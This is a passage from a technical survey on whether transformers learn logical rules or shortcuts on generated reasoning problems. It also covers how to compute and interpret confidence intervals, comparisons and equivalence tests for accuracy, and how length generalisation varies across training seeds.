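In randomly drawn graphs, a network usually has to look only one or two steps ahead. Saparov and colleagues designed a sampler that made all lookahead distances equally common and prevented simple shortcuts from working. They trained a small six-layer transformer on 883 million problems from this sampler. The transformer had nearly perfect accuracy on new problems from the sampler, on random graphs and on star-shaped graphs. A network trained on random graphs had low accuracy even on problems that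 required looking five steps ahead, although its training data included some such problems.

For each point, the successful network stored the set of other points reachable from it, and each layer combined these sets to cover longer paths. This procedure explained the network's answers on almost all of the problems examined.

These results count against the idea that transformers always learn shortcuts instead of the rule. But these problems never include a rule with several premises, each needing its own proof, and the network had over a thousand times as much training data as Zhang and colleagues used. As the graphs grew, fewer of the 14 training runs at each size learned even the training problems, and neither larger networks nor writing out the search steps solved this.

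### Writing out the steps

Enström and colleagues tested whether having a network write out proofs would prevent shortcuts on SimpleLogic. They used BART, a transformer similar in size to BERT that can generate text. One version wrote a whole proof followed by the answer. Another wrote one step at a time. It chose a rule, a program added the rule's conclusion to the facts, and the network then received the updated problem. The table gives the percentage of correct answers over all depths.

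| Method | Rules-first to rules-first | Rules-first to labels-first | Labels-first to labels-first | Labels-first to rules-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, answer only | 98.5 | 84.7 | 98.6 | 75.0 |
| BART, whole proof | 84.5 | 75.2 | 93.9 | 80.6 |
| BART, single steps with program | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 |

Writing whole proofs did not remove the shortcuts. The whole-proof network trained on labels-first problems scored 65.5% on rules-first problems of depth 3 and 76.5% at depth 6. But the share of true queries it labelled correctly fell from 35% to 3% over the same range, and by depth 6 it was answering "false" to almost everything.

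The single-step network was nearly perfect under every sampler, but the program did part of the reasoning. The network only had to find a rule whose premises were all among the facts, or recognise that the proof was finished. Its success is good evidence that it learned to apply one rule at a time, but not that it could keep track of a long proof by itself. Splitting the proofs into steps also gave it about 4 million training examples.

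*Can Transformers Reason Logically?* (Pan, Ganesh and colleagues, 2024) reports better results without such a program. The team trained transformers with 70 million and 160 million parameters to solve 3-SAT problems by writing out each guess, its consequences and any return to an earlier guess. Three samplers produced the problems. One drew clauses at random, another favoured some variables over others, and the third made pairs of satisfiable and unsatisfiable problems that differed in one place. Networks trained on problems from any one sampler were at least 99.1% accurate on all three, as long as the number of variables stayed within the training range.

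The networks' reasoning was less reliable than their answers. One trained on problems from the sampler that favoured some variables answered 99.8% of paired problems with 11 to 15 variables correctly, but only 86% of its traces were correct at every step. Accuracy also fell sharply on problems with more variables than in training. The change of sampler was also probably milder than in SimpleLogic, because all three samplers drew problems from the phase-change region, where the ratio of clauses to variables gives little help in guessing the answer.

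These networks are all much smaller than today's leading language models. The 2023 version of Zhang and colleagues' paper reports that T5 failed in the same way as BERT and also improved with balancing. Opedal, Re and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with A\* Post-Training* that large language models still frequently write incorrect or unnecessary steps in proofs. That doesn't show whether their accuracy depends on the sampler.

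### Whether the networks learned part of the rule

Zhang and colleagues are right that their networks did not learn the governing rule, since a network that had learned it would have solved every problem from either sampler. But a network can learn part of a rule and use statistical features for the rest. The rules-first network scored 96.0% on labels-first problems of depth 3, which would be surprising if it relied only on features whose meaning changes between samplers. Its results look more like those of a network that can apply rules for a few rounds but has to guess on deeper problems.

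Zhang and colleagues point out that accuracy fell slightly short of 100% even on shallow problems from the training sampler, as one would expect if the network relied on features that almost never settle an answer with certainty. But a network that applied the rules with occasional mistakes would also fall slightly short, so this result does not distinguish between the two explanations.

The evidence from the labels-first network is less clear. It scored 66.9% on rules-first problems of depth 1, which suggests that it could not reliably apply even a single rule. But when Enström and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same settings and seeds, the new network scored 92.5%. Such a large difference makes it unsafe to conclude from either network what labels-first training teaches.

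Examining a network's weights can give more direct evidence of partial learning. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers to decide which points in a graph have a path between them. The networks were almost perfect on new random graphs but solved almost none made of two separate chains. Such graphs may be hard for transformers even without a change in the kind of problem, since *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) reports that transformers struggled with separate chains even after training on them.

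Ye and colleagues then analysed a simplified transformer and proved that, under certain assumptions, its weights split into two parts. One part follows connections from point to point, as the correct procedure does. The other uses only the number of connections each point has, which is a useful clue in random graphs because well-connected points usually have a path between them. Trained networks contained both parts.

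The balance between the correct procedure and the shortcut depended on the training data. A simplified transformer with L layers can follow paths of up to 3ᴸ steps. If the shortest path between two points is longer than that, the correct procedure cannot find it, so training strengthens the shortcut. When Ye and colleagues removed graphs with such paths from the training data, the correct procedure accounted for nearly 100% of the weights, by their measure. The same change let an ordinary two-layer transformer solve the separate chains.

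Ye and colleagues' results show that a network can reach near-perfect accuracy on problems from one sampler by mixing the rule with a shortcut. But their explanation for the shortcut does not fit SimpleLogic, where BERT had enough layers for every training problem. There, the network may learn the statistical features before it learns a procedure spread over several layers, leaving few errors to push it towards the rule.

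## What a confidence interval around an accuracy covers

Another sample of test problems would have given a slightly different score, and a confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range around the score. A 95% interval comes from a method that, over many repeated samples, includes the true value 95% of the time. The interval that papers usually report covers only the variation from sampling problems from one generator, not the change in accuracy under another generator. For Zhang and colleagues' rules-first network, the interval extended less than a point either side of the accuracy, but the accuracy fell by nearly 40 points under another generator.

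### The usual interval

A trained network's true accuracy θ under a generator is the probability that it correctly answers a problem from that generator. If we score each answer 1 when right and 0 when wrong, each score has mean θ and variance θ(1 − θ). The measured accuracy p is the average score on n independent problems. Its variance is θ(1 − θ)/n, and its standard error is the square root of that.

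By the central limit theorem, p has a nearly normal distribution when n is large, so it falls within 1.96 standard errors of θ about 95% of the time. We do not know θ, so the usual formula puts p in its place:

p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n).

With 8,000 problems and 93% accuracy, the standard error is √(0.93 × 0.07/8,000), or about 0.29 points, and the interval extends about 0.6 points either way. With 100 problems and 50% accuracy, the standard error is 5 points and the interval extends about 10 points either way. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many problems.

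*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier et al., 2021) compared this standard error with the actual spread of accuracy across repeated resamplings of the data for three classification tasks. The two matched reasonably well.

### Small samples and perfect scores

The formula fails when a network gets everything right or everything wrong. The interval then has no width because p(1 − p) is zero, even though ten correct answers out of ten don't prove that the true accuracy is exactly 100%. When the accuracy is near 0% or 100%, the interval can also include impossible values. For 27 correct answers out of 30, it runs from 79.3% to 100.7%.

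The Wilson interval avoids both problems by keeping θ in the standard error. It contains every θ for which

(p − θ)² ≤ z²θ(1 − θ)/n,

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Solving for θ gives the limits

[p + z²/(2n) ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

The midpoint of this interval is slightly closer to 50% than p is. It is about the accuracy the network would have had with two more right answers and two more wrong ones.

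The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact probabilities instead of a normal approximation. If x of the n answers are correct, its lower limit L and upper limit U satisfy

Σₖ₌ₓⁿ C(n, k) Lᵏ(1 − L)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 0.025 and Σₖ₌₀ˣ C(n, k) Uᵏ(1 − U)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 0.025,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k problems out of n. At a true accuracy of L, a score of x or better would have a probability of only 2.5%, and at U the same holds for a score of x or worse. If every answer is correct, U is 100%, and if every answer is wrong, L is 0%. The method includes the true value at least 95% of the time, but its intervals are often wider than necessary.

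| Correct answers | Normal (%) | Wilson (%) | Clopper-Pearson (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 | 40.2–59.8 | 40.4–59.6 | 39.8–60.2 |
| 27 of 30 | 79.3–100.7 | 74.4–96.5 | 73.5–97.9 |
| 10 of 10 | 100–100 | 72.2–100 | 69.2–100 |
| 100 of 100 | 100–100 | 96.3–100 | 96.4–100 |

For 7,440 correct answers out of 8,000, the three methods agree to within about 0.1 points.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such intervals on simulated results, where they knew the true accuracy. With 100 questions, the normal 95% interval included the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and it did worse with fewer questions. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. Bootstrapping, which recomputes the score on many samples drawn with replacement from the original results, also did poorly. If the original score is perfect, every resample is perfect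 too, so the bootstrap interval has zero width.

Small samples are common when testing is expensive. *CogniLoad* (Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues, 2025) varied the length, difficulty and share of irrelevant statements in logic puzzles across 140 settings. It tested 13 open models on 100 puzzles per setting but most proprietary models on only 10. With 10 puzzles, even a perfect score in one setting is compatible with a true accuracy of about 70%. Averages over many settings are more precise, but they do not show the settings at which a model begins to fail.

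### When there are no failures

If a system fails with probability q on each independent trial, the probability of no failures in n trials is (1 − q)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper limit on q is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n.

If a model answers 100 out of 100 test problems correctly, the 95% upper confidence limit on its error rate is about 3%. The same calculation applies to training runs. If 23 out of 23 runs generalise, the upper limit on the share of runs that would fail is about 12%, however many problems each run is tested on.

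No finite number of correct answers brings the upper limit on the error rate down to zero. Getting it below 0.1% takes about 3,000 correct answers in a row.

The limit also applies only to problems drawn with the generator's probabilities. A network could fail on every problem of a type that makes up one in 10,000 of the generator's output, and a test of 100 problems would have a 99% chance of containing none of them.

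### Problems that are not independent

All these formulas assume the problems are independent. But many generators produce several questions about the same facts and rules, or several versions of one problem, so a network that misreads a rule may get a whole group of questions wrong.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a standard error that allows for such groups, or clusters. If sᵢ is the score on question i and SE is the ordinary standard error, the clustered one is

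√(SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − p)(sⱼ − p)),

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different questions in the same cluster. If scores within a cluster tend to rise and fall together, the sum is positive and the interval becomes wider. On DROP, a benchmark with many questions about each passage of text, the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one. On a set of mathematics questions translated into several languages, it was almost twice as large.

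When every cluster has m questions and the scores within a cluster have correlation r, the variance of the accuracy is about 1 + (m − 1)r times what it would be if the questions were independent. A test with ten questions on each of ten puzzles has 100 questions, but if r is 0.5, they give about as much precision as 18 independent ones. At 50% accuracy, the 95% interval then extends 23 points either way instead of 10. This concern applies to the pigeonhole problems of Tong and colleagues, since all 51,000 come from 36 arrangements of pigeons and holes.

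Clustered standard errors are unreliable when there are few clusters. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, intervals based on these errors were still too narrow. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) found that accurate intervals required both a smaller effective sample size and an adjustment to the degrees of freedom, which replaces the usual multiplier of 1.96 with a larger number.

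### Four sources of variation

A reported accuracy could have been different for at least four reasons:

- **Test problems.** The generator could have produced other problems.
- **Training run.** Another seed could have given a different network.
- **Model.** The experimenter could have trained another type or size of network.
- **Generator.** The test problems could have come from another program, or from the same one with other settings.

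An interval covers only the sources that the experimenter varied or that the formula allows for. The formulas above cover only the test problems.

Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, separate the variation between runs from the variation due to test items. Suppose that the true accuracy of different runs has variance σ², and that an experimenter tests each of R runs on n fresh problems. The variance of their average accuracy is then about

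[σ² + θ(1 − θ)/n] / R.

If the standard deviation between runs, σ, is 2 points, the accuracy of a single run tested on 8,000 problems at 93% has a total standard deviation of 2.02 points. Testing that run on 80,000 problems would lower this only to 2.00, while averaging two runs of 8,000 problems each would lower it to 1.43.

The same reasoning extends to all four sources. If their effects simply add up, and an experimenter tests R runs of each of M models on n fresh problems from each of G generators, the variance of the overall average is about

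σ²_generator/G + σ²_model/M + σ²_run/(MR) + θ(1 − θ)/(GMRn).

Only the last term depends on n. With a single generator, all of σ²_generator remains, and its size cannot be estimated from the results. Knopov and Shvai similarly point out that neither resampling a benchmark nor drawing new items from the same source accounts for the choice of benchmark.

Adding test problems can make a confidence interval more misleading. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) reports simulations in which scores also depended on the choice of prompt and judge model. As the number of items grew, intervals calculated without accounting for these choices became narrower and missed the true value more often.

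A program can also get a narrow interval without doing any reasoning. For example, a program that always answered "true" would score about 92.7% on 8,000 of Zhang and colleagues' rules-first puzzles with 80 rules, with an interval of 0.6 points either way. With a million puzzles, the interval would shrink to 0.05 points either way. It would correctly describe the program's accuracy on puzzles from that generator, but it would not show whether the program followed the governing rule.

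Papers differ in what their intervals cover. In *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, Hase and Bansal (2021) trained networks to compare how often different numbers appeared in a sequence. Their intervals cover variation across 5 to 10 seeds, each of which also changed the sampled dataset, but leave out the sampling of test problems. Hase and Bansal justify this by noting that with 50,000 test problems, sampling adds only 0.26 points either way at 90% accuracy. *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (2026) uses intervals that cover the sampling of test problems but treat the trained networks as fixed, and reports the variation between seeds separately.

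The largest source of variation depends on the experiment. Bouthillier and colleagues changed one source at a time across five tasks, using 200 seeds for each. Resampling the data caused the most variance. The initial weights generally caused less than half as much, about the same as the order of the training examples. These experiments used a single distribution for each task. On longer problems, runs may fall into two separate clusters, and variation between runs can then be much larger.

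Models and generators pose a further difficulty because researchers usually choose them by hand. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025), a guide to evaluating language models that screen research papers, advises authors to state which population an interval applies to. That population is clear for seeds, but there is no agreed population of generators to sample from, so listing the result for each generator is more informative than giving a single interval.

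### What the intervals of Schlegel and colleagues support

Schlegel and colleagues report that all their 95% intervals, calculated with the normal approximation, are within two percentage points. Their standard tests easily meet this limit, because with 8,000 problems the interval extends at most 1.1 points either way. At any accuracy, 2,401 problems are enough to keep it within two points.

These intervals support only the claim that scores would probably change very little if Schlegel and colleagues tested the same trained networks on new problems from the same generator with the same settings. They checked this by testing one network on five sets of relational problems. Its accuracy averaged 95.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.13 points. The formula predicts about 0.24 points for sets of 8,000 problems, but five sets are too few for that difference to mean much.

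They also trained five networks on relational data generated from different seeds, and accuracy differed by up to two points. Variation in training therefore mattered at least as much as the sampling of test problems. They did not report a similar check for other fragments or for problems unlike those in training. They fixed the training seed, so most of their scores appear to come from one run of each model.

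The intervals do not show how accuracy would change if the problems came from another generator. Accuracy on contradictions fell by 25 points when the proofs were long instead of short. This is consistent with a two-point interval because the scores on short and long proofs estimate different quantities. Likewise, RoBERTa scored 96% on constructed syllogistic problems and 54% on random ones. With 8,000 problems in each test, the intervals would extend about 0.4 and 1.1 points on either side of these scores, so neither score could have been predicted from the other's interval.

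The intervals make it very unlikely that the 25-point fall arose because the test with long proofs happened, by chance, to contain unusually hard examples. Each score is accurate to within two points, so the difference between them is accurate to within about √(2² + 2²), or 2.8 points, which is much smaller than the fall.

Averaging over three models raises a separate problem. The table shows how accuracy on random syllogistic problems changed with the number of sentences.

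| Model | 15–30 sentences | 40–45 sentences | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 86 | 61 | −25 |
| Electra | 82 | 70 | −12 |
| XLNet | 61 | 59 | −2 |
| Average | 76 | 63 | −13 |

The average loss was moderate, but RoBERTa's was almost twice as large. XLNet's accuracy had little room to fall, since always giving the more common answer would have scored 54%. The best model also changed, from RoBERTa on the shorter problems to Electra on the longer ones.

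If we treat the three models as a random sample of possible models, the 95% interval for the average loss is 13 ± 29 points. Three models are too few to estimate a typical loss, and they were not a random sample. RoBERTa's and Electra's individual losses are far larger than the sampling error.

On the constructed syllogistic problems, only RoBERTa learned the task, so Schlegel and colleagues reported its 96% accuracy alone and explained this in a footnote. Including the other two models, which scored about 50%, would have given an average of about 65%, which none of the models scored. But 96% alone leaves out the two models that failed, so the most informative summary is that one of the three models learned the task and scored 96%. If these had been three independent attempts with the same chance of success, the Clopper-Pearson interval for that chance would run from about 1% to 91%.

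### Comparing two conditions

To compare two accuracies, an experimenter should calculate an interval for their difference. When the two tests use separately drawn problems, as when one network faces two generators, the interval is

(p_A − p_B) ± 1.96 √(SE_A² + SE_B²).

Two scores' separate 95% confidence intervals can overlap even when the interval for their difference excludes zero, so checking for overlap is not a substitute for computing that interval. If the scores are independent and have equal standard errors, the interval for the difference excludes zero once the scores are 2.77 standard errors apart, but the separate intervals overlap until they are 3.92 apart.

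On Kaiser and colleagues' longest puzzles, which had 250 statements, GPT-5 scored 76% and o3 scored 68%, each on about 350 puzzles. Treating the puzzles as independent gives overlapping confidence intervals of 71.5% to 80.5% for GPT-5 and 63.1% to 72.9% for o3. But the interval for the difference runs from about 1 to 15 percentage points, so the results are evidence that GPT-5 did better.

When two networks answer the same problems, a paired comparison is usually more precise, because both tend to find the same problems hard. Suppose that network A gets b problems right that B gets wrong, and B gets c problems right that A gets wrong. Problems that both get right or both get wrong do not affect the difference, which is (b − c)/n with standard error

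√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

For example, on 1,000 problems, A might score 90% and B 88%, with b = 30 and c = 10. The paired interval for A's lead is 0.8 to 3.2 points. The formula for separate samples would give −0.7 to 4.7 points, which includes zero. An exact version, McNemar's test, gives the probability that 40 fair coin flips would split at least as unevenly as 30 to 10, which is about 0.2%.

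Pairing also works for a single network when the experimenter makes each altered problem from an original one, for example by deleting a necessary rule or adding irrelevant sentences. The experimenter then compares the network's answers to the two problems in each pair.

Detecting a small difference takes many questions, even with pairing. Miller calculates that a test needs about 969 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference. This assumes that the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5 and that each score is the model's probability of giving the right answer. If each score is instead based on a single right or wrong answer, the test needs about 3,900 questions under similar assumptions.

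Making many comparisons increases the chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent comparisons and no real differences, the chance that at least one 95% interval excludes zero is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons. For 20 comparisons, it raises the interval's multiplier from 1.96 to 3.02, which makes each interval about 54% wider. The correction matters when an experimenter tests many lengths or generators and then highlights the one with the largest drop.

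Schlegel and colleagues' results mostly hold after this correction. They made 15 comparisons between short and long contradictions, covering three models in five fragments. The models trained mostly on short proofs were less accurate on the long contradictions in all 15, by between 4 and 62 points. If every score is accurate to within two points, the corrected interval extends at most 4.2 points on either side of each difference. Only XLNet's 4-point drop on syllogistic problems is smaller than that.

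Authors who do not correct for multiple comparisons can at least say so. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026), a study of language models that look for money laundering, states that its intervals apply to one comparison at a time. It also warns that an interval containing zero does not show that two prompts work equally well.

### Showing that accuracy did not drop

If a confidence interval for the difference in accuracy between short and long problems contains zero, that does not show that accuracy held steady, because the interval may be wide enough to include a substantial drop. If a network scores 90% on 100 short problems and 90% on 100 long ones, the 95% interval for the difference extends 8.3 points either way, so a drop of five points is still quite possible.

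An equivalence margin δ is the largest difference the researcher considers unimportant. To show equivalence, the researcher must reject both a fall in accuracy of δ or more and a rise of δ or more. Testing each at the 5% level is the same as checking whether the whole 90% interval for the difference lies between −δ and δ. For a claim of "no drop", only a fall matters, so the lower limit need only be above −δ. Statisticians call this non-inferiority. *Suitability Filter* (2025) uses a test of this kind to decide whether a classifier's estimated accuracy on new data is within a margin of its accuracy on test data.

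If δ is two points, the example with 100 problems of each length can't show equivalence, because its 90% interval extends 7 points either way. With 8,000 problems of each length, the interval extends 0.8 points either way and the result shows equivalence. If the true accuracy is 90% at both lengths, an experimenter needs about 3,850 problems of each length for an 80% chance of showing equivalence.

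Schlegel and colleagues' networks averaged 94% on relative-clause problems both within and beyond the training lengths. If each score is accurate to within two points, this is good evidence against an average drop of more than about three points for these networks and this generator. It is not evidence about longer reasoning, though, because the contradictions hardly grew with problem length.

The researcher should choose the margin before seeing the results, since a margin chosen afterwards can be made just wide enough for the test to succeed. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends basing it on a practical requirement instead of a round number. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) fixed a margin of two accuracy points in advance, and reports "no difference detected" when an interval contains zero but does not meet the conditions for a stronger claim. If no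 margin was set in advance, *What to make of non-inferiority and equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* (2018) suggests reporting just the interval. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports the smallest margin that its data would support, so readers can decide whether it is small enough.

A claim about a training method, rather than one trained network, also needs enough training runs. Knopov and Shvai re-examined a comparison of two methods whose average scores differed by less than 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. With two runs per method, the comparison could not show that the methods were equivalent to within 0.01. They calculated that it had only about a 3% chance of doing so, and that an 80% chance would have required 12 runs per method even if the methods were exactly equal.

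## How results differ between training runs

Two training runs that differ only in their seed can do equally well on problems like those in training and very differently on longer ones. Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, trained ten transformers to add numbers of up to 40 digits. All ten were perfect on additions of the trained lengths and had a training loss close to zero. The best one also got over 98% of 100-digit additions right, but others did far worse, and the training loss did not predict which runs would generalise.

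### Addition with different seeds

Zhou and colleagues chose a format that makes long additions easier. The networks wrote the last digit of the answer first, as people do on paper, so each new digit depended only on two digits and a carry. Matching letters marked digits with the same place value. Without the reversal, 42 + 39 = 81 becomes a4b2 + a3b9 = a8b1. They also drew position codes at random from a range wide enough for the test problems, so the longer additions did not need codes that were absent from training.

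Zhou and colleagues trained 15 networks, one for each combination of three sets of initial weights and five data orders, to separate the effects of the two. Accuracy on long additions varied greatly between data orders even when the initial weights were the same. With some initial weights, however, the order made little difference, and they compare these weights to lucky lottery tickets. Three sets are too few to establish that some initial weights are lucky in this way. If 70% of runs succeeded whatever their initial weights, there would still be a 42% chance that at least one of the three sets succeeded with all five orders.

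Accuracy on long additions varied about as much between seeds for networks with 268 million parameters as for those with 25 million. It also rose and fell during a single run, so the result depends on when training stops.

Results also vary between runs for older types of network. In *The Fine Line between Linguistic Generalization and Failure in Seq2Seq-Attention Models*, Weber, Shekhar and Balasubramanian (2018) trained 50 copies of a recurrent network, which reads its input one symbol at a time. Each copy learned to replace every symbol in a sequence with three symbols from a matching set. The training sequences had 5 to 10 symbols and no repeats. All 50 copies scored at least 99.7% on new sequences of this kind, but their scores on sequences of 11 to 15 symbols ranged from 0.15% to 97.6%. The copy that did best on long sequences did worst on sequences with repeated symbols, scoring 45.7%.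 Across all 50, the two scores had a correlation of −0.71, so a run that generalises in one way may be less likely to generalise in another.

### Two clusters of runs

Ten runs are too few to show whether results spread out evenly or fall into groups. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of transformers of each size, changing only the seed. They used two tasks:

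- **Addition**, in a format like the one above. The networks trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and took a test with 40 digits, with 200 seeds for each size.
- **Counting**, in which a network given 5 and 9 must write 5, 6, 7, 8, 9. The networks trained on sequences of up to 30 numbers and took a test with 60, with 250 seeds for each size.

At many network sizes the results were bimodal, as one cluster of runs scored high on the longer problems and another scored low. The share of successful runs depended on the size of the network. On the counting task, no one-layer network generalised, however wide it was, although all were nearly perfect at the training lengths. With two layers, about 75% of runs succeeded, and at the largest sizes the failing cluster disappeared. On the addition task, highly successful runs appeared suddenly once the networks had three layers, or two attention heads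 (units that each carry out attention separately) per layer. The share of successful runs then rose gradually with size, but some runs still failed at the largest sizes.

If an experimenter trains only one network of each size, and the runs happen to fail at three sizes and succeed at the fourth, accuracy will seem to jump at a critical size, even though only the chance of success has changed. Zhao and colleagues found that accuracy jumped in this way for some seeds and rose smoothly over the same sizes for others.

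Exact match could produce two clusters by itself. Suppose a network gets each of 40 digits right with independent probability r. It gets the whole answer right with probability r⁴⁰, which is 96% when r is 99.9%, 67% when r is 99% and 1.5% when r is 90%. Runs that differed smoothly in their accuracy per digit could therefore pile up near 0% and 100%. To check for this, Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure. For each problem x in the test set X, they took the network's largest loss on any token of the correct answer, and then averaged over the problems:

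error = (1/|X|) Σₓ maxᵢ L(x, i),

where L(x, i) is the loss on token i when the network has the correct tokens before it. The runs still formed clusters, although the failing runs in counting were more spread out. Exact match therefore cannot be the whole explanation.

The same split appears in a test of structural generalisation. Zhao and colleagues trained transformers to turn statements into questions, using examples that fit both a rule that moves the first auxiliary verb to the front and a rule that moves the main one. Only the second rule gives a grammatical question for "my unicorn who doesn't sing does move". Of 80 six-layer networks, most scored 100% on sentences like this and some scored 0%. Three-layer networks clustered around 70%, applying neither rule consistently.

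### Averages over runs

When runs form two clusters, their average may describe none of them. If a share q of runs succeeds with average accuracy m₁, and the rest fail with average accuracy m₀, the mean over all runs is

qm₁ + (1 − q)m₀.

Suppose that 20% of training runs succeed and score 98%, while the rest fail and score 5%. The mean is 23.6%, which is far from every run's score. The standard deviation is 37.2 points, so reporting "23.6 ± 37.2" suggests a range from −14% to 61%, which includes negative scores, which are impossible, and leaves out every successful run.

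The mean can also fall while the successful runs improve. When Zhao and colleagues widened their four-layer counting networks, mean accuracy first fell and then rose, but the average among runs that scored above 50% rose throughout. The mean fell because fewer runs succeeded. For example, suppose that failing runs always score 10%. If the share of successful runs drops from 80% to 50% while their average rises from 85% to 95%, the overall mean falls from 70% to 52.5%.

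An average over successful runs can rise even when no run has improved. If success means scoring above 50%, a run that drops from 55% to 45% is no longer counted, and the average of the remaining runs can be higher than before.

A small spread between runs does not show that a method is reliable. In *Attending to Memory Writes Reduces Seed Variability in Recurrent Length Generalization* (2026), a study with seven seeds, one method averaged 33% at four times the training length, with a standard deviation of 16.7 points. At eight times the training length, the standard deviation was only 2.9 points, but the average had fallen to 23%. The runs agreed more closely because they were all near chance.

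### Best runs

Many papers report only the best of several runs. If each run succeeds independently with probability q, the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ.

The table compares this with the mean, using the same scores of 98% for success and 5% for failure.

| Share of runs that succeed | Mean accuracy | At least one success in 5 runs | At least one success in 10 runs |
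|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.7% | 23% | 40% |
| 20% | 23.6% | 67% | 89% |
| 50% | 51.5% | 97% | 99.9% |
| 80% | 79.4% | >99.9% | >99.9% |

The best of ten runs will probably look excellent whether the method works 20% or 80% of the time. Comparing methods by their best runs is also unfair if one method gets more runs. If each run has a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 49% with three runs and 89% with ten. Zhou and colleagues compared the best of their ten runs with four earlier methods. They had the best of ten runs for one of these methods and used published figures for the other three.

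If the best training run produces a network that correctly adds nearly all 100-digit numbers, this proves that the architecture, data and training method can produce such a network, but it gives little evidence of how often they will.

For some questions, it matters only whether a network can learn a task at all. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, compared theories about which tasks transformers can solve. For each task, they trained networks on inputs of size 8 to 32 and tested them on sizes up to 256, using three network sizes, nine types of position code and five seeds. They counted a task as solved if at least one of its 135 runs stayed above 90% at every size, on a scale where guessing scores zero. Six of the 16 tasks met this standard. If every run had only a 2% chance of success, 135 runs would include at least one success 93% of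 the time, so "solved" here means that a transformer can learn the task, though perhaps very rarely.

Failure in all 135 runs is stronger evidence that a task is difficult, but it does not show that success is impossible. Binary addition was among the unsolved tasks, although Zhou and colleagues had achieved length generalisation on decimal addition with their special format.

Another convention is to average several of the best runs. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) gives the mean of the five best runs for each task, counting only runs with 100% accuracy at the training lengths. Readers cannot work out from such a mean what share of runs generalised.

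### What to report

The most informative report gives the score of every run, for instance by plotting one dot per run at each problem length. It also gives the share of runs that succeeded, with a confidence interval, and the accuracy a run needed to count as a success. The interval matters because most experiments have few runs. If 2 out of 10 runs succeed, the Wilson interval for the share is 6% to 51%, compared with 15% to 26% if 40 out of 200 succeed.

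Experimenters should choose the threshold before seeing the results. When the clusters are far apart, almost any threshold between them gives the same share. When many runs fall near the threshold, reporting the share at two or three thresholds shows how much it depends on the choice.

Readers also need to know which runs the experimenters left out and how they decided when to stop training. *Attending to Memory Writes* used the model from the point in each run where loss was lowest on new problems of the training length, so scores on longer problems could not influence the choice.

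If the experimenters pick a best run, they should test it again on fresh problems. Suppose that ten runs all have a true accuracy of 97%, and each is tested on a separate set of 1,000 problems. On average, the highest score will be about 0.8 percentage points too high. This error is small compared with the gap between two clusters, but it can matter when comparing two methods that both work well.

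### Two ways to sort a list

In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) looked inside networks to find out why some runs generalise. Each network received 16 different whole numbers, drawn at random from 1 to N (128 or 256 in most experiments), and had to write them in increasing order. The networks were transformers with two layers, one attention head per layer and no position codes. They all saw the same training data in the same order and differed only in their initial weights.

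The trained networks sorted random lists of 16 perfectly. Gatmiry and colleagues then removed only the second layer's attention and retested the networks on lists of 16. Some still sorted every list, while the others got almost none right. Removing the first layer's attention made every network fail. Gatmiry and colleagues call networks that work without the second layer's attention single-stage, and those that need it two-stage.

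The two-stage networks stayed almost perfect on longer lists, even those containing every number from 1 to N, while the single-stage networks did not. Removing one component therefore revealed a difference at the training length that was not visible in ordinary accuracy, and this difference predicted which runs would generalise.

Small changes to the initial weights greatly changed the share of networks that became two-stage. Before training, the weights are random numbers, here with a standard deviation of 0.01. With N at 128, 26 of 100 runs became two-stage. When Gatmiry and colleagues raised the standard deviation to 0.013 in the second layer only, all 100 did, but when they instead raised it to 0.012 in the first layer only, none did. They suggest that the layer with larger initial weights learns faster, so a first layer that starts with larger weights may solve the task before the second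 becomes involved. A success share therefore applies only to the training set-up that produced it.

### Why small gaps between numbers matter

After writing a number, the network must find the next larger one in the list. In a single-stage network, most of the attention usually goes to the correct number, but some goes to slightly larger ones. The rest of the network must then pick the right number out of this mixture. On lists of 16, about 3.6 numbers each received more than 4% of the attention, compared with 8.7 on lists eight times as long. In the first layer of a two-stage network, the figures were 1.5 and 3.1.

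Longer lists are harder because their numbers are closer together. If a list has K different numbers drawn from 1 to N, the average gap between neighbours in the sorted list is

(N + 1)/(K + 1).

With N at 256, the average gap is about 15 for lists of 16 numbers and 4 for lists of 64. A list of 256 must contain every number, so every gap is 1.

Lists of 16 contain almost one pair of consecutive numbers on average, but only about one in 400 contains four consecutive numbers. Lists of 64 contain nearly one such group of four on average. A network can therefore score almost perfectly at the training length without being able to sort groups of numbers this close together.

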